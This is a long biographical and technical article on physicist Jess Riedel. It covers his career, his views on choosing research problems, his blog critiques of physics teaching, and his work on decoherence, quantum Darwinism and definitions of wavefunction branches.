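# Jess Riedel: from quantum decoherence to the AGI lock-in report

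## Career, blog and choice of research problems

C. Jess Riedel is a theoretical physicist at NTT Research, a basic-research company in Sunnyvale, California, owned by the Japanese telecommunications group NTT. He studies decoherence, the process by which large objects lose their visible quantum behaviour. He also wrote "AGI and Lock-In" (2022) with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, a report on whether advanced AI could fix important features of society in place for a very long time. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI able to do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

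Riedel, a specialist in quantum foundations, came to write about AI through effective altruism. Members of this movement use evidence and argument to work out how money or working time can do the most good, and then act on the answer. Many give to health charities in poor countries. Others believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. They reason that far more people may live in the future than live now, so anything that shapes the whole future matters enormously. The standard objection is that nobody can foresee the effects of an action that far ahead.

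Riedel has taken part in the effective altruism movement's discussions for years, sometimes as a critic. When the Centre for Effective Altruism proposed funds in which appointed managers would spend donors' money, he wrote on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that he liked the idea on the whole. But he worried that direct control of "a firehose of cash" would make the Centre an attractive target for usurpers, even if its current staff were honest.

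### From Princeton to NTT Research

According to his homepage, Riedel studied physics at Princeton from 2003 to 2007 and was a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, from 2007 to 2012. From 2009 he did his research at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico under Wojciech Zurek, who helped build the theory of decoherence. The slides for Riedel and Zurek's *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment* (2010), a talk Riedel gave in Benasque, Spain, list both Santa Barbara and Los Alamos as affiliations.

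The University of California, Santa Barbara, lists Mark Srednicki as the degree supervisor for Riedel's thesis, *Redundant Information and the Quantum-Classical Transition* (2012), but Riedel names Zurek as his advisor in his profile on PhysicsOverflow, a question-and-answer site for physicists. Presumably the university needed one of its own professors to sign. The thesis deals with quantum Darwinism, Zurek's account of how many observers can agree about the state of an object because its surroundings hold many copies of the same information.

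From 2012 to 2014, Riedel was a postdoctoral researcher at IBM's Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, with Charles Bennett, a founder of quantum information theory. The two continued to publish together. In 2019, they and the economist Robin Hanson wrote a reply to the "aestivation hypothesis", which proposes that we see no alien civilisations because they are dormant, waiting for a colder universe in which computation takes less energy. Riedel worked from 2014 to 2019 at the Perimeter Institute, an independent physics institute in Waterloo, Ontario. He joined NTT Research in October 2019 and now leads the Foundations and Theory group in its Physics & Informatics Lab.

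None of these research posts was at a university, partly by choice. In a November 2020 interview with his employer, NTT Research's *Jess Riedel on Decoherence, Research and Academia*, Riedel said he had looked for institutions willing to pay for speculative work on foundational questions, and had watched many colleagues in universities and industry bend their research "to fit the prevailing fashion". The lab he joined has a practical project, the coherent Ising machine, an optical device for solving optimisation problems. If the machine's photons are disturbed too much by their surroundings, they lose the quantum effects that might speed up a computation, so a better theory of decoherence could conceivably help to protect those effects. Riedel called such an application "not at all guaranteed" and said he is driven mainly by curiosity.

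### What decoherence is

Quantum mechanics allows an electron to be in a superposition, a state that combines two positions. The evidence is the interference pattern that builds up when many electrons pass one at a time through a plate with two slits. They land in bands that could not form if each electron went through only the left slit or only the right. Two particles can also be entangled, meaning they share a joint state but neither has a complete state of its own. Neither superposition nor entanglement has been observed in everyday objects such as chairs. The quantum-classical transition is the way these effects become undetectable in large objects, and physicists have no single agreed theory of it.

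Decoherence is a large part of why we don't see everyday objects in two places at once. Suppose a grain of dust is in a superposition of two places, and an air molecule bounces off it. The molecule's new direction depends on where the grain was, so the molecule now carries a record of the grain's position. If the record is clear enough to distinguish the two places, interference disappears from every measurement an experimenter could make on the grain alone, even if no one reads the record or knows it exists. In an ordinary lit room, air and light constantly make such records. The superposition still exists, but it now includes the grain's surroundings, and no practical experiment can detect it.

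Riedel describes this as the environment "learning" about the system, but only in the sense that a hard drive "knows" which keys a typist pressed because it holds a record of them. He reads Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in the same way, as a limit on what any physical system can know about any other. He went further in the interview, saying that once one system knows as much about another as the principle allows, the missing information is "not just hidden, but in fact non-existent", and he cited Bell's theorem as the way to make this precise.

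Bell's theorem alone does not establish that, though many physicists would agree with it. The theorem rules out local hidden facts, meaning those that distant events cannot instantly influence. The pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm gives every particle an exact position, accepts non-local influences, and reproduces the standard predictions.

### Important, neglected and hard to replace

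Riedel tries to choose research problems that are both very important and neglected by other researchers. He told NTT Research that many scientists consider only importance and end up on topics that already have plenty of people working on them. He measures his success by what he calls replaceability, and says his goal is "to be as irreplaceable as I can be." He counts his work as replaceable if someone else would have reached more or less the same results, perhaps a couple of years later, had he never done any research.

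This standard is demanding, and unusual in academia, where publishing a result six months before anyone else earns the credit. By Riedel's measure, the value of doing so is only that the result is available about six months sooner. He has applied the same test to other people's work. While discussing which papers belonged in a database of research on the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy), he agreed that one should be "less excited about a paper that was likely to soon happen anyways".

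The standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened if Riedel had stayed out of physics. A researcher can also be irreplaceable by working on something too unimportant for others to pursue, so the standard depends mostly on judging importance, which is difficult. Riedel has acknowledged this difficulty. He and his collaborator refused to make a paper's importance or quality a criterion for their database because it was "too hard for us to assess". Judging importance is more practical for one researcher picking his own topics than for two people sorting a whole literature, but that does not make the judgement more reliable.

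Riedel argues that decoherence is "criminally understudied". He considers the basic features of quantum mechanics the most profound and unintuitive things we know about the physical world. Physicists still disagree about how to understand these features, and he thinks decoherence is the most insightful and precise theory they have of the quantum-classical transition. He attributes its neglect partly to the older theories being "good enough" for most practical purposes, and partly to subtler reasons that "bleed into philosophy".

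The first of these can also count against the field. If the textbook rules of measurement already predict laboratory results, a sceptic can say that few people work in the field because there is little to gain. Riedel replies partly that understanding is valuable in itself. But he also expects definite results, chiefly an exact definition of wavefunction branches, the components of a large system's quantum state that each describe one classical course of events. Riedel argued in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!* (2025) that such a definition could replace measurement by human observers in the axioms of quantum theory.

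He conceded in the interview that many researchers disagree with these points, "and especially on the likelihood that further progress can be made". That is a telling place for the disagreement to fall. Effective altruists usually compare causes by three things: how much is at stake, how few people are working on it, and how tractable it is, meaning how far extra work would get. Riedel's rule has the first two and leaves out the third, which is exactly where his critics press. (He did not mention effective altruism in the interview, and plenty of scientists have come to like neglected problems without it.)

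In practice, Riedel does weigh tractability. For years he worked on using decoherence to detect dark matter and other particles that interact very weakly. By 2020 he only dabbled in it, because the main barrier had become the extreme difficulty of the experiments, where a theorist's skills are of little use.

### foreXiv and the Legendre transform

Riedel's blog, foreXiv, grew out of his doubts about persuasion. He told NTT Research that people, himself included, are stubborn, so he gave up trying to change the minds of those around him. He thinks it works better to broadcast "quirky opinions into the ether", where they can reach the few young researchers around the world who already lean the same way but have never heard anyone put those views into words.

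Several of his most popular posts are about bad teaching. Graduate students often sense that an explanation is incomplete, and better ones exist in the research literature but are hard to find. Professors repeat what they were taught because they have never come across the better version and have no time to look for it. Textbooks and review articles should pass on these better explanations but, in Riedel's view, mostly fail to. He cites grateful emails from students as evidence, but this evidence is weak because students who were happy with their textbooks had no reason to write. He admits that the view may be self-aggrandising. He has also supplied a worked case, which is a better test of the view than the emails.

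Every physics student learns the Legendre transform in classical mechanics. It converts between the Lagrangian, *L*, which depends on position and velocity, and the Hamiltonian, *H*, which depends on position and momentum. Riedel (2017) opened *Legendre transform* by asking readers to look away from the screen and recall what the operation accomplishes mathematically, and what property makes it, rather than some other transform, the right link between the two functions. He admitted that a month earlier he could not have given even the definition.

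He then went to Herbert Goldstein's *Classical Mechanics*, to his knowledge the most widely used textbook on the subject. Goldstein takes a function *f* of two variables, *x* and *y*, and writes *u* for the slope of *f* in the *x* direction. To describe things by *u* and *y* instead of *x* and *y*, he defines a new function *g* = *f* − *ux* and shows that small changes in *g* depend only on small changes in *u* and *y*. Riedel objects that this never defines a transform. The new function is supposed to depend on *u* and *y*, but its formula still contains *x*. He asks whether *x* can always be eliminated, what happens if there is no solution for *x* or more than one, and how *u* can be an independent variable when its definition depends on *x*. The Fourier transform, by contrast, is an unambiguous recipe for turning one function into another.

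Riedel is equally critical of Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz's *Mechanics*. The book just states the Hamiltonian as a formula, which for a single coordinate with velocity *v* is *H*(*p*, *q*, *t*) = *pv* − *L*. It lists the variables of *H* but not those of *L*. Riedel calls this "an impressive sleight of hand" because it hides a step. Momentum *p* is the slope of *L* with respect to velocity, so to get a function of *p*, the reader must first solve that relation for *v* and substitute the result into the formula. He leafed through seven or eight more mechanics books in the library and found them as bad or worse.

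A clean definition takes one line. Two differentiable functions of one variable are Legendre transforms of each other, as nLab's *Legendre transformation* puts it, if their derivatives are inverse functions: whatever one derivative does to a number, the other undoes. (nLab is a wiki for mathematics and physics.) Take *f*(*x*) = *x*². The notes *legendre transform* work it out in three steps:

1. The slope of *f* is *p* = 2*x*. Turned round, this gives *x* = *p*/2.
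2. Form the combination *g* = *px* − *f*(*x*), which is 2*x*·*x* − *x*² = *x*².
3. Replace *x* by *p*/2, so that *g*(*p*) = *p*²/4.

We can check this against the definition. The slope of *g* is *p*/2, which reverses the doubling in the slope of *f*. For example, *f* has slope 6 at *x* = 3, and *g* has slope 3 at *p* = 6. The condition on derivatives determines *g* only up to a constant, which the combination in step 2 fixes. Goldstein's *g* is the same function with the opposite sign.

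In the example, *x*² can be read as the kinetic energy of a particle of mass 2 moving at velocity *x*, and *p*²/4 as the same energy written in terms of its momentum *p*. Applying the transform again goes back from momentum to velocity, which is why it can turn *L* into *H* and *H* into *L*.

Riedel's questions about *x* can now be answered too. The recipe works only if each slope occurs at a single point, which is guaranteed when the function is strictly convex, meaning that its slope always increases. The function *x*³ is not convex. Its slope, 3*x*², equals 3 at both *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, so step 2 gives *g* = 2 from the first point and *g* = −2 from the second, and the recipe does not define a single function *g*.

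In most mechanics problems the kinetic energy is a convex function of velocity, so students who follow Goldstein get the right Hamiltonian without knowing why. Riedel grants that the hidden assumptions hold for physical Lagrangians, but the usual Lagrangian for electromagnetism is an exception. One of its momenta is zero whatever the corresponding velocity is, so students who have learned only the recipe will be surprised to find that they can't solve for that velocity and need extra methods that Paul Dirac developed.

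Vladimir Arnold's *Mathematical Methods of Classical Mechanics*, a standard text, defines the Legendre transform properly for convex functions, which counts against any claim that all textbooks fail. It still fits Riedel's main complaint, because a clear explanation was available for decades without displacing the muddled ones.

### GitWikXiv

Riedel proposed his remedy before he wrote the Legendre post. He published "Beyond papers: GitWikXiv" on 16 April 2015 and three follow-ups by 20 May. The name combines Git (the system programmers use to track and merge changes to shared code), wikis, and arXiv, the server on which physicists post their preprints. Riedel wanted to make academic papers universally collaborative, so that other researchers could correct and extend them after their authors had finished.

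The last follow-up set out a longer-term plan with three pillars. Extracts in Knowen's *Media Coverage* describe one of them, "Scientifica", a single linked document that would lead a reader from basic concepts to the forefront of research. Researchers would maintain it as a sort of Wikipedia for all of science. Knowen was a start-up attempting something similar. Riedel called it an early prototype, though a month earlier he had judged it "just a skeleton".

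Riedel thought it was very important to have one central place. If only one document counts, he wrote in the first follow-up, on 27 April, "any two parties who disagree are forced to meet". But the 20 May follow-up, which described Scientifica, was titled "A path to forkable papers". Forking a document means copying it and developing one's own version, which lets people who disagree avoid meeting. Software projects can allow this because somebody decides which changes enter the main version, but science has no such person. Riedel saw the difficulty and thought Scientifica would need a stronger way of reaching consensus than Knowen or the expert-written encyclopedia Scholarpedia had, something closer to the big particle-physics collaborations, where very large groups of authors have to agree on one text.

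Researchers also have little career incentive to do this writing, because hiring committees count papers and a month spent improving a shared explanation of the Legendre transform doesn't produce one. Another follow-up, on 9 May, suggested an open standard for attribution, which is relevant to this problem. The original post did well on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Five years later Riedel told NTT Research that he still thought the ways scientific knowledge is stored and taught were "truly terrible", and that his own work on them had so far been limited to blogging and informal discussion. But he had just written a project proposal for a colleague who was collecting ideas that philanthropists might fund.

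## Redundant records: the work with Wojciech Zurek

Decoherence explains why nobody sees a chair in two places at once, but it doesn't explain why everybody in the room agrees on where the chair is. If a single air molecule carried the only record of a dust grain's position, whoever caught that molecule could learn the position, but nobody else could check it. In their Benasque talk, Riedel and Zurek therefore called decoherence "only part of the story".

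Riedel helped to develop an account in which copied information explains why observers agree about what they see. People rarely interact directly with the things they look at, and instead catch some of the light that has bounced off them. If that light holds many copies of the same information, each observer can use a different copy without disturbing the object, and their reports will agree. Zurek calls this quantum Darwinism because the states we see are the ones that leave the most copies of themselves.

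Only some states can do this. Zurek calls them pointer states, after the pointer on a measuring dial: they survive contact with the environment, which can copy them again and again. Zurek (2014), in *Quantum Darwinism, classical reality, and the randomness of quantum jumps*, gave a short proof that such states must be perfectly distinguishable from one another. Suppose an interaction leaves two states of a system, *u* and *v*, unchanged, while it moves a measuring device into state *A*ᵤ or *A*ᵥ. Quantum evolution preserves the overlap between states, which is 1 for identical states and 0 for states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. So the overlap before the interaction must equal the overlap after it:

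⟨*u*|*v*⟩ = ⟨*u*|*v*⟩ × ⟨*A*ᵤ|*A*ᵥ⟩

Either *u* and *v* have zero overlap, or the device ends up in the same state in both cases and has recorded nothing. "Here" and "there" have zero overlap, but "here" and "a superposition of here and there" overlap, so nothing can make distinct records of both and leave both intact. Which distinguishable set gets copied depends on the interaction and isn't determined by the proof. Light and air bounce off things at particular places, so the environment mostly copies positions.

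### Counting the copies

To count copies, physicists measure how much a piece of the environment reveals about the system. They use the mutual information

*I*(*S*:*F*) = *H*(*S*) + *H*(*F*) − *H*(*SF*)

where *S* is the system, *F* is a fragment of its environment, and *H* is entropy, the uncertainty about a state, measured here in bits. The redundancy is the number of separate fragments that each supply all but a small fraction, δ, of *H*(*S*).

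In a simple example, the system is one qubit, which has two basic states, 0 and 1, and starts in an equal superposition of them. Five environment qubits all start at 0, and each flips to 1 if the system is 1. The six qubits end up in the joint state (|000000⟩ + |111111⟩)/√2. As a whole they have a definite state, so their total entropy is 0. Any smaller group of them looks like a coin toss between all 0s and all 1s, so its entropy is 1 bit.

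| Environment qubits in the fragment | *H*(*S*) | *H*(*F*) | *H*(*SF*) | *I*(*S*:*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one to four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |

One environment qubit is enough to reveal whether the system is 0 or 1, and a second, third or fourth adds no new information. A graph of mutual information against fragment size therefore has a plateau, the signature of quantum Darwinism. Each of the five environment qubits holds a full copy of this information, so the redundancy is 5.

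The extra bit at the end is purely quantum. Someone holding all five environment qubits could also predict the result of a different measurement on the system, one that distinguishes "0 plus 1" from "0 minus 1". Losing a single qubit makes that impossible, which is why nobody does this with the light in a room.

### A grain of dust in sunlight

Earlier calculations used small abstract models, which gave no idea of the numbers in everyday life. In their 2010 paper, Riedel and Zurek worked out a more realistic case, in which a hot body such as the Sun lights a small insulating sphere from one direction while the sphere is in an equal superposition of two places. They assumed that the sphere is too heavy to recoil and that the light's wavelength is much longer than both the sphere's width and the distance between the two places.

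Under these conditions a single photon reveals very little, because it scatters almost identically from either place. But the small differences add up over many photons. Once the elapsed time *t* is much longer than the decoherence time τ, the redundancy is

*R* = (*t*/τ) / ln[1/(2δ ln 2)]

Copies therefore accumulate at a steady rate. Their number also depends only weakly on how complete each copy must be. By this formula, requiring each copy to hold 99% of the information instead of 90% cuts the number of copies by slightly more than half.

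The paper's best-known figure is that one microsecond of sunlight records the location of a dust grain one micrometre across about 100 million times. This looks far too high. Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, so only a few thousand photons strike a grain of that size in a microsecond, and there can't be many more records than photons to carry them. The error probably comes from using a formula that assumes the grain is much smaller than the wavelength of the light. The grain is about twice as wide as a wavelength of green light, so the formula greatly overstates how much light it scatters. A few thousand records would still be plenty for a roomful of observers, and the number grows for as long as the light is on.

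Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, also criticises the calculation for covering, in visible light, only objects smaller than a virus. Strasberg adds that the copies lie in tiny shifts in the phase of the light waves, which human eyes can't detect; we see a flower by its brightness and colour. Strasberg accepts that scattered light holds redundant information about everyday objects, but argues that counting copies doesn't show whether anyone could read them.

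Riedel and Zurek also found that decoherence alone does not guarantee redundancy. If light arrives equally from every direction, as in a uniform oven, the sphere still decoheres quickly, but no part of the light holds a usable record. The sphere can leave a record only by changing the directions of photons, and here photons already fill every direction equally.

### What copying needs

Such exceptions are rare, as Zwolak, Riedel and Zurek (2013), in *Amplification, Redundancy, and the Quantum Chernoff Information*, proved. They considered any environment whose pieces start out uncorrelated, don't interact with one another, and leave the pointer states undisturbed. An observer collects some of the pieces and guesses which of two pointer states the system is in. The chance of a wrong guess falls exponentially as the number of pieces grows, and the quantum Chernoff information, ξ, measures how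 fast. For an environment of *N* pieces, the redundancy is roughly

*R* ≈ *N*ξ / ln(1/δ)

Suppose the environment qubits in the earlier example are noisy, and each starts at 0 with probability 0.9 and at 1 with probability 0.1. Then ξ = −ln(2√(0.9 × 0.1)), or about 0.51. If observers need only 90% of the information, a copy takes about 4.5 qubits, and 1,000 qubits hold about 220 copies. Noise makes the copying less efficient but doesn't stop it. But if each qubit is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, flipping it changes nothing, so ξ is 0 and there are no copies, as with the uniform oven. The exceptions are rare in the sense that any slight imbalance would bring some copies back.

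The 2016 follow-up *Amplification, Decoherence, and the Acquisition of Information by Spin Environments* points out that the formula also lets experimenters estimate redundancy from single pieces of the environment. This avoids reconstructing the state of a whole fragment, which gets exponentially harder as the fragment grows.

The proof relies on the pieces leaving one another alone. Photons do so almost perfectly, but air molecules constantly collide. Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Redundancy in Decoherence and Quantum Darwinism*, had already simulated what collisions of this kind would do. They surrounded one qubit with 16 others, which interacted with it about 100 times more strongly than with each other. In the simulation's units of time:

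- The central qubit decohered at around 2.5, when there was still hardly any redundancy.
- By 10, the plateau had formed and a few environment qubits were enough to reveal its state.
- As the time approached 250, interactions within the environment broke the plateau down.
- By 500, an observer needed almost half the environment to learn anything.

The information still existed at the end, but only in correlations between the environment qubits. Riedel and colleagues compare this to a pair of playing cards, where you can't tell from one card alone whether the two have the same suit. Sixteen qubits is a very small environment, but they also proved that the same thing happens in the limit of an infinitely large one.

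In a quantum state picked at random, an observer typically needs half the environment to learn about an object. States with many copies of that information are therefore extremely unusual, and a system of this kind loses the copies as it settles into equilibrium. This also explains why we learn about our surroundings mainly from light, even though air usually decoheres large objects more effectively.

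### Picking out one past

Redundant copies might also solve a problem about the past. In the consistent histories approach, which the physicist Robert Griffiths introduced, a history is a sequence of events at different times. A set of alternative histories is consistent if they don't interfere, so that the probability of "this history or that one" is the sum of the two separate probabilities. The problem is that countless sets are consistent, and almost all of them look nothing like the world we see.

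In *The Objective Past of a Quantum Universe* (2013), Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak proposed keeping only histories that have left records in many separate parts of the environment. In their example, a qubit goes into an equal superposition three times, and after each time three fresh environment qubits copy its state. This gives eight histories, from 000 to 111, each with probability 1/8. History 010, for instance, leaves the nine environment qubits in the state 000111000.

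Infinitely many consistent sets fit this process. But if the whole history must have records in at least three separate places, the final state splits into branches in only one way, apart from combining some of the branches. Two matching systems are not enough. Two qubits in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 give matching results when both are measured as 0 or 1, but also when both are measured as "0 plus 1" or "0 minus 1", so the state doesn't determine which pair is the real set of alternatives. By a known theorem, three matching systems remove that ambiguity.

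This is a neat result about a deliberately artificial model. Riedel and colleagues assumed that the universe is already divided into parts, such as atoms or small volumes of space, and a different division could give different branches. Griffiths would also question the need for the result, since he regards incompatible sets of histories as equally valid descriptions that differ only in their usefulness.

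The paper promised a companion that would complete the connection to quantum Darwinism. According to Strasberg, it never came out, though Riedel shared a draft in 2026. Riedel now sees the definition of branches as the real point of quantum Darwinism.

### The experiments of 2018

Three groups reported tests of quantum Darwinism in 2018. Each looked for the plateau, using an environment small enough to measure piece by piece.

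In *Experimental signature of Quantum Darwinism in photonic cluster states* (2018), Ciampini, Pinna and colleagues in Rome, Vienna and Belfast encoded four qubits in two photons, using each photon's polarisation and path. One qubit was the system and the other three were its environment. When the environment qubits were linked only to the system, the plateau appeared, meaning that two of them carried no more information about the system than one did. When the team also linked the environment qubits to each other, the plateau vanished. The team prepared both states with a fidelity of about 91%.

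At the University of Science and Technology of China, Jian-Wei Pan and colleagues used six photons, one as the system and five as the environment, as in the worked example. *Emergence of Classical Objectivity of Quantum Darwinism in a Photonic Quantum Simulator* (2018) gives the mutual information between the system and each of the 31 possible groups of environment photons. The mutual information exceeded 70% of the system's entropy for small groups, then levelled off. It fell short of 100% mainly because the prepared states were impure.

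Fedor Jelezko's group at Ulm University, with Zurek among the collaborators, studied an environment that occurs naturally in diamond. *Revealing the emergence of classicality in nitrogen-vacancy centers* (2018) describes their experiment on the spin of a single electron at a defect in a diamond. The environment was the nearby carbon-13 nuclei, which act as tiny magnets. On average, only about four of them interact strongly with the electron.

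Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Darwinism, an Idea to Explain Objective Reality, Passes First Tests* covered the three experiments in July 2019. It described them as rudimentary but reported that "so far, the theory checks out".

Riedel told Quanta Magazine, and also wrote in an FAQ on foreXiv, that nobody should have expected any other result. Quantum Darwinism is what the standard equations of quantum mechanics imply for an object together with its surroundings, with no new law added, so anyone who knows the set-up can calculate the result in advance. He told the magazine that quantum Darwinism is "most like an internal self-consistency check on quantum theory itself". If the plateau had failed to appear, physicists would have suspected the equipment or quantum mechanics itself, and the experiment would not have shown quantum Darwinism in particular to be wrong.

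His argument is strongest against the two photon experiments, where the researchers deliberately prepared states that already contained the copies. Korbicz's 2020 review, *Roads to objectivity*, likewise said that such a result "comes as no surprise". Zurek made the related complaint that the photon teams imposed the pointer states themselves, whereas in the diamond the environment selects them.

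Riedel made a modest case for doing the experiments, calling them "good exercise" because the measurements are hard enough to push laboratory techniques forward. A better reason is that the theorems about redundancy apply only if the pieces of the environment start out nearly uncorrelated and barely interact, and quantum mechanics alone doesn't determine which real environments meet that condition. Experiments on natural environments can therefore show where quantum Darwinism applies, even if they can't refute it. The diamond experiment was a small start, and the Rome group showed what happens when the condition fails.

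Experiments have not yet distinguished quantum Darwinism from close rivals. Paweł Horodecki and others have developed spectrum broadcasting, which also requires that observers can read their copies without disturbing anyone else's. Mauro Paternostro, who worked on the Rome experiment, expects that tests to distinguish the two will be difficult to find.

### After Zurek's 2025 book

Zurek brought several decades of this work together in *Decoherence and Quantum Darwinism*, published in March 2025. In a February 2026 column, *Are the Mysteries of Quantum Mechanics Beginning To Dissolve?*, the science writer Philip Ball judged that Zurek had "almost tied up the loose ends". Zurek hopes to reconcile two old rivals, the Copenhagen and many-worlds interpretations. He says that the quantum state both describes what we can know, as in the Copenhagen interpretation, and is reality itself, as in the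 many-worlds interpretation, where every possible outcome happens in some branch.

Copying explains why observers in the same branch agree, but the other branch remains in the equations. In the six-qubit example, the five copies always agree with each other, yet the final state still contains both the all-0s term and the all-1s term. Ball was most persuaded by the point that all the copies must be identical, but his conclusion that a single classical world has to emerge doesn't follow from it. Zurek wrote in 2014 that both outcomes are present after a system decoheres and "There is no collapse." Ball does list why one outcome occurs rather than another among the unsolved problems.

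Other physicists also have reservations. Sally Shrapnel of the University of Queensland told Ball that Zurek's approach is elegant but leaves open what the underlying quantum reality is. Renato Renner of ETH Zurich pointed to contrived but feasible experiments in which observers could not agree on the outcome.

It is also unclear how common quantum Darwinism is in nature. Strasberg argues that it needs finely tuned interactions that few real systems have, and that it conflicts with the general tendency of systems to settle into equilibrium. The 2012 simulation also suggests this. Strasberg proposes counting records of past events instead of copies of an object's current state. Dinosaur bones, for example, are evidence that dinosaurs once existed. A light detector may absorb the photon it registers, so there is no longer a photon for the records to match, but the click still leaves many traces.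 In many of Strasberg's models, copies of the current state are temporary while records of the past persist. The idea grew out of emails in early 2026 with Riedel about how generic quantum Darwinism is, and Riedel later gave critical feedback on the manuscript.

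## Wavefunction branches and later physics at Perimeter and NTT

Most researchers in quantum Darwinism want to explain why observers agree, and *Roads to objectivity* compares the main versions of the theory on that basis. Riedel holds the minority view that the theory matters mainly because redundant records could supply a mathematical definition of wavefunction branches. The branches in the six-qubit example are obviously the all-0s term and the all-1s term, but physicists have no agreed procedure for finding the branches in the quantum state of a storm.

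### Why system and environment are not enough

Decoherence theory usually starts with a physicist choosing a system and calling everything else its environment. In his 2025 article, Riedel argues that the obvious systems don't last, since objects form and break apart. Physicists can instead use local averages, such as the density or momentum of the matter in a small region, and the consistent histories approach can handle these. But the right variables and level of detail also change as the universe cools or "as winter submits to spring", and physicists have to choose them case by case.

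To show the gap, he imagines receiving the complete quantum state of every atom in a room, with no labels for which atoms belong to a coffee cup and which are drifting in the air. What Python script would take that state as input and return the branches? He asks three things of the output:

1. The branches form a tree. They split as time passes and don't rejoin, at least until the system reaches thermal equilibrium.
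2. Each branch has nearly definite values for large-scale quantities, and these values roughly follow the classical laws of motion.
3. No feasible measurement can tell the superposition of branches from a lottery in which just one of them is real. Riedel calls this effective collapse.

Some philosophers who accept many worlds, notably David Wallace, think branches are approximate patterns that need no exact definition. Riedel's direct reply is little more than an appeal to the reader ("deep down you know it's unsatisfying!"). His better argument is that without a definition, physicists can't answer some ordinary scientific questions, such as how fast branches form and whether they stop forming before or after a system reaches equilibrium. He concedes that a definition would not remove all the mystery from measurement.

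### Records spread through space

Riedel (2016), in *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, took a first step, which *Physical Review Letters* published in 2017. He assumed only that the world consists of small sites with fixed locations, like qubits on a grid. Let Π*ᵢ*ᶠ be the operation that keeps only the part of the state |ψ⟩ in which a measurement on region *F* would give result *i*. Two separate regions *F* and *G* record the same fact if, for every *i*,

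Π*ᵢ*ᶠ|ψ⟩ = Π*ᵢ*ᴳ|ψ⟩

The part of the state that survives is branch *i*. In the six-qubit example, keeping only the part where the second qubit is 0 leaves the all-0s term, and so does keeping only the part where the fifth qubit is 0.

A large system holds records of many facts, and these might not fit together into one set of branches, even if each fact is recorded redundantly. Riedel's counterexample is the Shor code, a way of protecting quantum information from errors. It uses nine qubits, arranged here in a three-by-three grid. Each row can be in the state |000⟩ + |111⟩ ("plus") or |000⟩ − |111⟩ ("minus"), and the grid is in an unequal superposition of all three rows plus and all three rows minus. Any single row reveals the sign, so the sign has three records. But the qubits within a row always match, so every column contains the same number of 1s. Any single column reveals whether that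 number is odd or even, so this fact also has three records. The two facts are incompatible, like position and momentum, so the grid has two conflicting sets of branches. A larger grid would give each fact more records, but the conflict would remain.

The layout causes the trouble because every row crosses every column. Riedel says that one fact "pair-covers" another if two of its records, between them, overlap every record of the other. He proved that if no fact in a collection pair-covers another, all the facts fit into a single set of branches. The order of operations on overlapping regions can affect the result, but without pair-covering, the proof can always use another record elsewhere, where the order makes no difference.

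A simpler test sets a single length ℓ and includes only facts with at least three records, each less than ℓ across and more than ℓ from the others. Any two records of one fact can then touch at most two records of another, leaving at least one untouched. (Riedel states this result with ℓ as the radius of each region, but his proof needs ℓ to be the diameter.) His 2013 work with Zurek and Zwolak also needed three records, but relied on a fixed division of the universe into parts. In the newer test, records can occupy regions of any shape, and records of different facts can overlap.

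Elliot Nelson and Riedel applied the idea to the early universe in *Classical branches and entanglement structure in the wavefunction of cosmological fluctuations* (2017). In their model of a single quantum field, short-wavelength fluctuations in many separate regions each record the configuration of the long-wavelength ones. Nelson and Riedel interpret this as branching in a setting with no observers.

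The theory doesn't determine the value of ℓ. Riedel suggested, "poetically", about 20 centimetres, so that the branches would reflect whatever several human brains could record. He also had not shown that the branches survive small errors in the records. By 2025 he thought the branches probably don't form a tree, which means the 2017 definition probably fails the first of his three requirements.

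The number of records is also a poor guide to whether a branching is permanent. Experimenters have made molecules of about 10,000 protons and neutrons interfere with themselves, although each of those particles in a sense records where the molecule is. Riedel suggested in the 2017 paper that a better measure might be the complexity of the operation needed to recombine the branches. Two later proposals start from this idea.

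### Rival definitions

Zurek's definition of objectivity, based on redundancy, is easy to calculate. But it relies on mutual information, which also includes quantum correlations that someone measuring only a fragment can't use. In spectrum broadcasting, Korbicz and the Horodeckis therefore put the condition on the state itself. The system and the observed fragments must have the joint state

ρ = Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* |*i*⟩⟨*i*| ⊗ ρ*ᵢ*⁽¹⁾ ⊗ ρ*ᵢ*⁽²⁾ ⊗ …

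Here *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *i*, and ρ*ᵢ*⁽¹⁾ is the state of the first fragment when that outcome occurs. Each fragment's states for different outcomes must be perfectly distinguishable, so that every observer can read the outcome with certainty.

The two definitions may differ less in practice than in theory. In *Branching States as The Emergent Structure of a Quantum Universe*, Touil, Anza and colleagues proved that if decoherence is good and discord, a measure of how much of a correlation is quantum, is small, the state of the system and its environment must be close to a simple branching form, with little entanglement inside each branch. But all of this work starts with a system that has already been chosen, so it can't supply Riedel's Python script.

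Two proposals based on complexity don't require a chosen system. The complexity of a change is roughly the number of elementary operations needed to make it, where each operation acts on a few neighbouring sites. Theorists expect the complexity of a large system's state to grow steadily for a very long time, which would make branches increasingly hard to recombine.

In *Wavefunction branching*, Taylor and McCulloch call two components of a wavefunction branches if they are much easier to tell apart than to swap. For example, if a million qubits are in a superposition of all 0s and all 1s, measuring one qubit is enough to distinguish the components, but turning one component into the other requires flipping all million.

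Don Weingarten instead chooses the branches that make one quantity as small as possible:

*Q* = Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* (*Cᵢ*² − *b* ln *pᵢ*)

*Cᵢ* is the complexity of branch *i* compared with empty space, *pᵢ* is its probability, and *b* is an adjustable constant. The first term favours simple branches and the second favours few branches. Splitting a branch into two equally likely halves raises the second term by *b* ln 2, or about 0.69*b*, for that branch. The split is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the average squared complexity by more than 0.69*b*.

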